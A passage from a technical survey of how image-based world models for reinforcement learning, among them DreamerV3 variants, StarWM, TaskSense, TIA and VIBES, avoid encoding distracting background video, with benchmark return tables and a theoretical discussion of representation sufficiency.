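The most direct fix is to remove the film from the image the decoder has to reconstruct. *Make the Pertinent Salient* does this in DreamerV3 with Segmentation Dreamer, which uses a mask marking the pixels that belong to the robot and the objects it handles. The encoder still receives the ordinary image, film included, but the decoder has to output a copy in which every unmarked pixel is black. The masks change only what the decoder is trained to output, so the finished agent runs without them. In the 64 × 64 example, a mask marking the target would remove the background's variance of 40 from the loss, and even a linear autoencoder with one unit would then keep the target.

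With exact masks from a simulator, training with distractors performed as well as training on the original scenes. Where no simulator is available, the paper fine-tunes a general-purpose segmentation model on one, five or ten labelled images. That model sometimes misses part of the robot, and the decoder would then learn to draw black where an arm should be. To limit this problem, the world model has a second decoder that predicts the mask. If this decoder marks a pixel as relevant and the segmentation model does not, training ignores the colour error on that pixel. The paper reports the largest benefits on tasks with sparse rewards, which makes sense because the mask identifies the relevant objects before the agent has received any reward.

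The method needs someone who knows which pixels matter. This is easy for a robot arm and a cube, but the paper excludes Atari games, where the relevant pixels are hard to specify. A mask also removes only what lies outside it. If the walker's colour shifts or the camera moves, the pixels inside the mask change, and the decoder still needs information about that change to reconstruct them. Every method that selects image regions has the same limit.

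A person can also describe the task in words. Shen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *World Models with Configurable Perception*, train an encoder on triplets of an image with distractors, a sentence describing the task, and the same image without the distractors. The encoder combines the sentence with pretrained DINOv2 features and learns to output the features of the clean image. They then freeze the encoder, train a dynamics model on its latents, and plan by searching for actions whose predicted outcome is close to the latent of a goal image.

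Shen and colleagues use moving distractors that resemble the target, such as extra T-shaped blocks in a task about pushing one such block. With eight distractors, their model kept 83.8% of its distractor-free success rate across three environments, compared with 42.0% for the other world models. Training those models on images with the same number of distractors did not reliably close the gap. These distractors are difficult for any method that relies on motion or predictability, because they move just as the target does. But the encoder needs a clean version of every distracting image. Shen and colleagues get these pairs by pasting distractors into clean recordings, and footage that is cluttered from the start has no clean version.

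### The agent's own actions

An inverse dynamics model predicts which action the agent took between two successive images, and training it requires no labels beyond those actions. The image regions that help this prediction usually belong to the walker's body, because the movement of its legs is evidence about the torques on its joints and the film is not. Two world models from 2026 use inverse dynamics to choose where to apply reconstruction.

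StarWM, by Zhang and colleagues, changes only the encoder and decoder of DreamerV3:

1. The encoder turns the image into an 8 × 8 grid of feature vectors.
2. Four learned queries each distribute attention over the 64 cells.
3. The attention-weighted averages of the cells enter the recurrent state, which the model carries forward and the policy learns from.
4. The decoder draws the attended cells from that state. A small separate VAE, which receives the whole grid, draws the rest, and the model discards its latent when it imagines the future.

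By default, only the inverse dynamics loss and a contrastive loss adjust the attention. The contrastive loss makes the attended features of successive frames similar to each other and different from those of randomly chosen frames. The reconstruction error affects what the state records about the attended cells, but not where the attention goes. When Zhang and colleagues let the reconstruction and dynamics errors adjust the attention as well, the return on the walking task with shuffled video frames fell from 873 to 181. On the cheetah task, the same change spread the attention almost evenly over the grid.

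TaskSense, by Islam and Huber, filters the image before encoding it. A small network takes the previous latent state and outputs a probability of keeping each cell of an 8 × 8 grid. During training, the model samples a mask from these probabilities and multiplies the image by it. The encoder receives the masked image and the mask, and the decoder reconstructs only the masked image. A penalty on the total probability shrinks the mask, while an inverse dynamics loss keeps it from shrinking to nothing. On the cheetah task, the learned mask kept the legs but suppressed the torso as well as the film. Since the mask depends only on the previous state, an object that has just appeared cannot influence it until the next step.

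### Returns with and without a film

The table gives StarWM's average returns over three training runs. In the "Video" condition, a film plays in order behind the agent. In StarWM-R, a reward prediction loss also adjusts the attention. The agents trained for 1 million steps on the plain scenes and 3 million with video.

| Task | DreamerV3, plain | StarWM, plain | DreamerV3, video | StarWM, video | StarWM-R, video |
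|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker, walk | 954 | 944 | 327 | 905 | 857 |
| Walker, run | 750 | 687 | 95 | 379 | 503 |
| Cheetah, run | 895 | 763 | 73 | 453 | 405 |
| Cartpole, swing up | 840 | 864 | 160 | 309 | 771 |
| Finger, spin | 555 | 559 | 218 | 465 | 391 |
| Ball in cup | 965 | 948 | 118 | 114 | 304 |
| Mean | 826 | 794 | 165 | 437 | 538 |

With video, StarWM did far better than DreamerV3 on five of the six tasks, but it came close to its return without video only on the walking task. With shuffled frames, the mean returns after 1 million steps were 247 for DreamerV3, 472 for StarWM and 542 for StarWM-R. The decoder-free R2-Dreamer averaged 574 with ordered video, slightly more than StarWM-R, but only 140 with shuffled frames. With ordered video, three training runs took about 26 GPU-hours per task for R2-Dreamer and 94 for StarWM, which still has to train an image decoder.

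Islam and Huber tested TaskSense with a random video frame behind the agent at every step. The table gives average returns over five runs of 500,000 steps.

| Task | DreamerV3, plain | TaskSense, plain | DreamerV3, random frames | TaskSense, random frames |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cartpole, swing up | 849 | 865 | 125 | 140 |
| Cheetah, run | 885 | 755 | 267 | 402 |
| Hopper, hop | 266 | 221 | 1 | 2 |
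| Walker, stand | 977 | 977 | 966 | 972 |
| Walker, walk | 963 | 959 | 738 | 894 |
| Walker, run | 724 | 474 | 286 | 531 |
| Mean | 777 | 708 | 397 | 490 |

Nearly all of the gain with random frames comes from the cheetah task and the walker's walking and running tasks. Both agents failed on cartpole and hopper. TaskSense scored higher with random frames in the background (531) than on the plain scene (474). Random frames seem unlikely to help, so the returns may vary a good deal between runs.

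The StarWM and TaskSense papers both describe their method as matching DreamerV3 on plain scenes. That is fair for most tasks, but both methods scored lower than DreamerV3 on the two running tasks. StarWM scored 763 on the cheetah against DreamerV3's 895, and TaskSense scored 474 on the running walker against 724. One of StarWM's ablations suggests that its narrow attention is a cause. When only the dynamics loss trained the attention, the attention was more diffuse, and the plain cheetah return was 881 instead of 752. Zhang and colleagues point out that unfocused attention loses no information when there is nothing to filter.

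These control tests varied only the background. The full Distracting Control Suite also varies the agent's colour and the camera's position relative to the agent, and selecting regions cannot remove those distractors.

### What inverse dynamics leaves out

Inverse dynamics objectives train an encoder to predict the agent's actions, so the encoder can lose things that matter to the task but that the agent does not control. Rakelly, Gupta and colleagues (2021), in *Which Mutual-Information Representation Learning Objectives are Sufficient for Control?*, prove that an encoder can be ideal for inverse dynamics and still unusable for the task. They call an encoder sufficient if it merges two states only when each action has the same best achievable return in both states. They assume perfect optimisation and data that cover every state, so an objective that fails under these assumptions has no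 guarantee of sufficiency in practice either.

In one counterexample to inverse dynamics objectives, one of two actions leads to a reward, and the starting state determines which. An encoder that merges the two starting states still allows perfect prediction of the action, because each action leads to a recognisably different next state. But the merged latent no longer indicates which action to choose, and the policy trained on it earned half the best possible return. Predicting the current reward as well does not help, because both starting states can have the same reward.

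Rakelly and colleagues also tested this in a simple video game in which a paddle catches falling fruit. They trained encoders on 50,000 transitions from random play, froze them, and trained a policy on each. The inverse dynamics encoder did not record the fruit's position precisely, because the paddle has no effect on the fruit. Policies using it learned more slowly and reached lower returns. The gap grew when they replaced the background with ten coloured circles, redrawn at random on every step. They compare this with a car waiting at a traffic light. The driver doesn't control the light, so an encoder trained this way may drop its colour.

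The ball-in-cup task resembles the fruit game, since the agent moves the cup and the ball only follows on its string. With video, StarWM did no better than DreamerV3 on this task. Its contrastive loss does not help it represent the ball, because the loss favours features that stay constant within an episode and differ between episodes, and the ball keeps moving.

Adding reward prediction helped on both cartpole and ball in cup, but much more on cartpole. With ordered video, default StarWM's attention gathered near the ends of the track instead of on the cart. StarWM-R attended to the cart and pole, and the return rose from 309 to 771. Zhang and colleagues note that an 8 × 8 grid can be too coarse for tiny objects, which may partly explain the smaller gain on ball in cup.

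TaskSense depends on inverse dynamics in a similar way. Islam and Huber explicitly assume that the features predicting the agent's actions are the ones that matter for the task. Their six tasks rarely test this assumption, because in most of them the reward depends on the agent's own body.

### The reward, with two world models

Reward is the most direct evidence of relevance, but one reward per step is a weak training signal for an image encoder. Fu and colleagues therefore kept the decoder and used the reward to decide which of two latents should hold each part of the scene. Their method, Task Informed Abstractions (TIA), trains two complete world models side by side, a task model that has to predict the reward and a distractor model that has to be useless for predicting it.

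To enforce the second requirement, they train a small network to predict the reward from the distractor model's latent as well as it can. They then train the distractor model to make this network's predictions worse, which removes any information about the reward from its latent. The two models reconstruct the image together. Each draws a picture, x⁺ from the task model and x⁻ from the distractor model, and a learned mask M, with values between 0 and 1, blends them:

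M · x⁺ + (1 − M) · x⁻

The two models could meet all these objectives with the task model reconstructing the whole image and the distractor model encoding nothing. Fu and colleagues prevent this by also training the distractor model to reconstruct the whole image on its own. The policy learns only from the task model's latent.

In one environment used to test TIA, a blue block has to reach a goal among similar distractor blocks. Dreamer often mistook a yellow distractor for the blue block, while TIA's task model isolated the block and the goal. TIA also outperformed Dreamer on control-suite tasks with car videos, and its advantage in the block environment grew with the number of distractors. Throughout training, the distractor model's reward network did no better than always predicting the average reward, so the separation worked as intended.

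TIA is sensitive to the balance between its task and distractor models. If the distractor model is too strong, it takes over the reconstruction and the task model loses information the policy needs. If it is too weak, it captures nothing and TIA becomes Dreamer. The risk is greatest early in training, when a random policy earns few rewards and the adversarial penalty has little signal. One setting of the two loss weights worked for all six Atari games, but the control-suite tasks needed different settings. Fu and colleagues expect TIA to do worse when rewards are very sparse.

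Methods that split the latent have scored below DreamerV3 in later comparisons. Denoised MDP, from 2022, uses the reward and what the agent can control to decide what each part of the latent holds. In the StarWM tests with ordered video, it averaged 96, below DreamerV3's 165. On the robot-arm tasks with photographed rooms, TIA scored 274 on lifting the cube and 47 on turning the tap, Denoised MDP scored 155 and 71, and the larger DreamerV3 scored 607 and 851. These comparisons may understate both methods. Zhang and colleagues ran Denoised MDP with its recommended default settings, and Freed and colleagues took the robot-arm scores from an earlier paper that ran each method only three times. Zhang and colleagues suspect a more basic problem, that the reconstruction loss and the separating loss in these designs push a shared latent in opposite directions.

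### The reward, without a decoder

Bisimulation dispenses with images as a target. It groups situations by what follows from them. In a partially observed task, a situation is the whole history of images and actions so far. Two histories belong to the same group if they meet two conditions for every action:

- they give the same distribution of immediate rewards;
- they give the same probability of moving into each group at the next step.

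Two histories belong in the same group if they end with the walker in the same pose and with the same velocities, regardless of the video playing in the background. The definition is circular, and many groupings satisfy it, including one that puts every history in its own group and discards nothing. The useful grouping is the coarsest, which merges as many histories as the conditions allow and still supports the best policy.

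The bisimulation agent from 2020 trains its encoder so that the distance between two latents matches the difference in their rewards plus a discounted distance between their predicted next latents. This objective can fail early in a sparse-reward task. Before the agent has earned any reward, all the rewards it has seen are equal, so an encoder that maps every image to the same point satisfies the loss exactly.

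Freed and colleagues aim for the groups themselves instead of distances. Their method, VIBES, maximises the sum over time steps of

ln p(r_t | s_t, a_t) + ln [ p(s_t | s_{t−1}, a_{t−1}) / p*(s_t | full history before t) ]

where s_t is the latent, a_t the action and r_t the reward. The first term is *reward sufficiency*. It is largest when the latent and the action predict the reward as well as anything could.

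The second term, *dynamics sufficiency*, compares two predictions of the next latent. The dynamics model p predicts it from only the previous latent and action, while a second network, the adversary p*, uses every earlier image, latent and action. Suppose the latent records the walker's posture but not how fast its legs are swinging. The adversary can infer the speed from earlier images, so it predicts the next posture better than the dynamics model does. The term then becomes negative, and training pushes the encoder to include the speed. With an optimal adversary, the term is never above zero on average, and it reaches zero when the latent holds everything in the history that helps predict the next latent.

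Unlike a world model's KL term, this objective does not penalize the encoder for recording information that neither network can predict. If a goal jumps to a random place, the two networks' predictions are equally bad, so the encoder can record the new position without penalty.

The objective also does not penalise the encoder for recording a random film frame, so it does not remove distractors by itself. Freed and colleagues prove that maximising it brings the encoder as close to sufficiency as the networks allow, but an encoder that keeps the full history is also sufficient. When the film's frames play in order, a latent that tracks the film perfectly scores as highly as one that ignores it. Only latents between these two extremes score lower, such as one that records where a passing car is but not how fast it is moving.

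They credit the bottleneck, the latent's fixed length and noise, with removing the distractors, but this limit is not especially tight. The length is 1, and the noise in every coordinate has a standard deviation of 0.01. For a latent with d coordinates and noise variance σ², the standard formula for a noisy channel gives an upper bound of

(d/2) · ln( 1 + 1/(dσ²) )

nats per step. With 30 coordinates, for example, this is about 87 nats, ten times the 8.7 nats needed to identify one film frame out of 6,000. So the bottleneck would not force out a film that the encoder had a reason to keep. In VIBES it has none, because no decoder rewards it for the film, and this may matter as much as the noise. Freed and colleagues acknowledge that their theory does not cover this step. The evidence for it is empirical: the method's returns under distraction and the low share of latent neighbours that came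 from the same room.

### Predicting future features

Contrastive prediction drops the decoder without relying on the reward to define relevance. *Contrastive World Models* replaces Dreamer's reconstruction loss with a matching task:

1. Take the model's latent state at time t and the actions for the next h steps.
2. Encode the real image from time t + h into a grid of patch features.
3. Score how well the state and actions match each patch.
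4. Compare this score with the scores of patches from other images in the batch.

The loss is low when the true future image scores higher than the others. In a batch of 50 images, a state that carries no information gives a loss of ln 50 ≈ 3.9 nats per patch. Once the state is enough to identify the right image with certainty, the loss is zero and more detail can't lower it, whereas a pixel decoder's loss keeps falling with added detail until the reconstruction is perfect.

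On three control-suite tasks with plain backgrounds, this method and Dreamer reached similar returns. With bouncing balls in the background, it matched or beat Dreamer on two of the tasks. With colour video, it did much better than Dreamer on all three. Each training step was also substantially faster because there was no decoder to train. The experiments were small, with three runs per task, and used an older version of Dreamer.

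The result is somewhat surprising, because a film that plays in order is a good cue for identifying a future image. If a street scene is playing behind the walker now, the image ten steps later probably shows the same street. Rakelly and colleagues analyse objectives of this kind, which maximise the information that the current latent and action give about the next latent. They prove that such an objective is sufficient for every possible reward function, and in the fruit game it was the only one of the three they tested that worked in every case. It is sufficient because it retains everything predictable, so in theory it has to keep a film that plays in order, though it can discard one whose frames appear at random, as the 2021 temporal predictive coding method does. *Contrastive World Models* reports returns but not what the latents contain, so they may still encode the film.

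Leaving the actions out of the prediction loses different information. In a variant of the fruit game, the paddle has a gripper that must be open to catch anything, and a single action opens or closes it. The current image does not indicate whether the gripper will be open at the next step. An encoder trained to predict the future from the current state alone captured whether the gripper was open no better than chance, and the policy could only move under the fruit and open or close the gripper at random.

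The comparison images can also cause errors. *MInCo* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a cheetah that lies in the same posture for several steps early in training because its policy is still random. The contrastive loss treats the neighbouring frames as negative examples even though they show the same body state. If a film is playing in the background, it may be the only thing that distinguishes those frames, in which case the loss rewards encoding it.

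MInCo shifts each image by a few pixels in two different ways and trains the encoder so that one copy's features predict the other's, without using comparison images. Sun and colleagues also gradually increase the weight of the latent dynamics loss and add an inverse dynamics loss. They report higher returns than earlier world models on robotic control tasks with moving backgrounds. But both copies of the image contain the same background film, so the matching loss does not push the encoder to drop it. According to the theory of Van Assel and colleagues, an augmentation must vary a nuisance to remove it, and a small shift varies only the position of the image. Any filtering of the film probably comes from the other two losses, and the inverse dynamics loss has the weakness that Rakelly and colleagues describe.

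### When the reward changes

A latent that keeps only what one reward needs, as VIBES's does, is a poor starting point for a task with a different reward. Freed and colleagues do not measure this effect, but the reacher task suggests an example. VIBES grouped scenes that differ only by a rotation, which is an ideal simplification when the task is to touch the target. If a new task rewarded the arm for pointing towards the top of the image, the latent would lack the arm's orientation, and no policy trained on the frozen encoder could recover it.

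Training a bisimulation encoder on walking encourages it to merge images that differ only in distance travelled, but a "stop at the marker" task would need that distance. The encoder loses less useful information when the tasks share most of their relevant factors.

The other signals change less when the reward changes. StarWM's default attention does not use the reward at all. A mask over the robot and its objects can be reused for any task that involves the same objects, although a new policy still has to be learned. Shen and colleagues' method goes further toward reuse across tasks, because changing the sentence changes the latent it produces from the same image. Predicting future features should transfer best, since Rakelly and colleagues prove it sufficient for every reward, but it transfers so well because it keeps most of the nuisance. They conjecture that an encoder that works for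 every reward function must keep at least as much information as the most compact latent that predicts everything predictable. If they are right, a latent cannot both ignore the film and work for any future task.

### What a good return can hide

Researchers usually judge these methods by return, which can hide what a latent has lost. In *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026) tested for such losses on three simple tasks with no distractors: a pendulum, a cartpole and the reacher. They gave each world model the start of a recorded episode and the actions that followed, and had it predict its own latents several steps ahead. The score is the share of variance in the latents computed from the real images that these predictions explain.

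One study compared DreamerV3 with two models that have no decoder. TD-MPC2 learns by predicting rewards, values and its own latents, while LeWM learns only by predicting its own latents and never uses the reward. DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2 could earn high returns even when their predictions were poor. On cartpole, a version of TD-MPC2 given a single image and the true velocities earned 865, almost the same as the 878 it earned from the simulator's true state. Its predictions 30 steps ahead explained only 5% of the variance, against 83% for the version with the true state. With the same image and velocity inputs, LeWM's predictions explained 94% of the variance, but it earned only 195.

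They then removed TD-MPC2's reward, value and policy networks and planned with its latent dynamics alone. On the pendulum and cartpole tasks, the returns of the image-based versions dropped sharply because the networks trained on the reward had been compensating for the inaccurate dynamics. An engineer has to replace those networks when the reward changes, so a high return on the old task is weak evidence that the latent will support a new one.

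This strengthens the case for keeping some reconstruction in the loss. Even before the agent receives any reward, a decoder can train the latent to record objects that the agent does not control and that do not affect the current reward. Islam and Huber add that removing the decoder loses the generative model needed for planning by imagination. That argument is weaker, because Dreamer's policy learns from imagined latents, not images, and VIBES and *Contrastive World Models* both train policies this way without a decoder.

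Reconstruction does not guarantee accurate predictions either. DreamerV3 reconstructs its images, yet on cartpole its predictions ten steps ahead explained 64% of the variance when it learned from images and 95% when it learned from the true state. Across the models, probes recovered positions with errors of 0 to 7% of chance level in most conditions, while errors for velocities ranged from 3 to 22%. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider trace part of the problem to velocity, which no single image shows. A pixel loss helps little with velocity because the speed of a pole changes very few pixels in any one frame.
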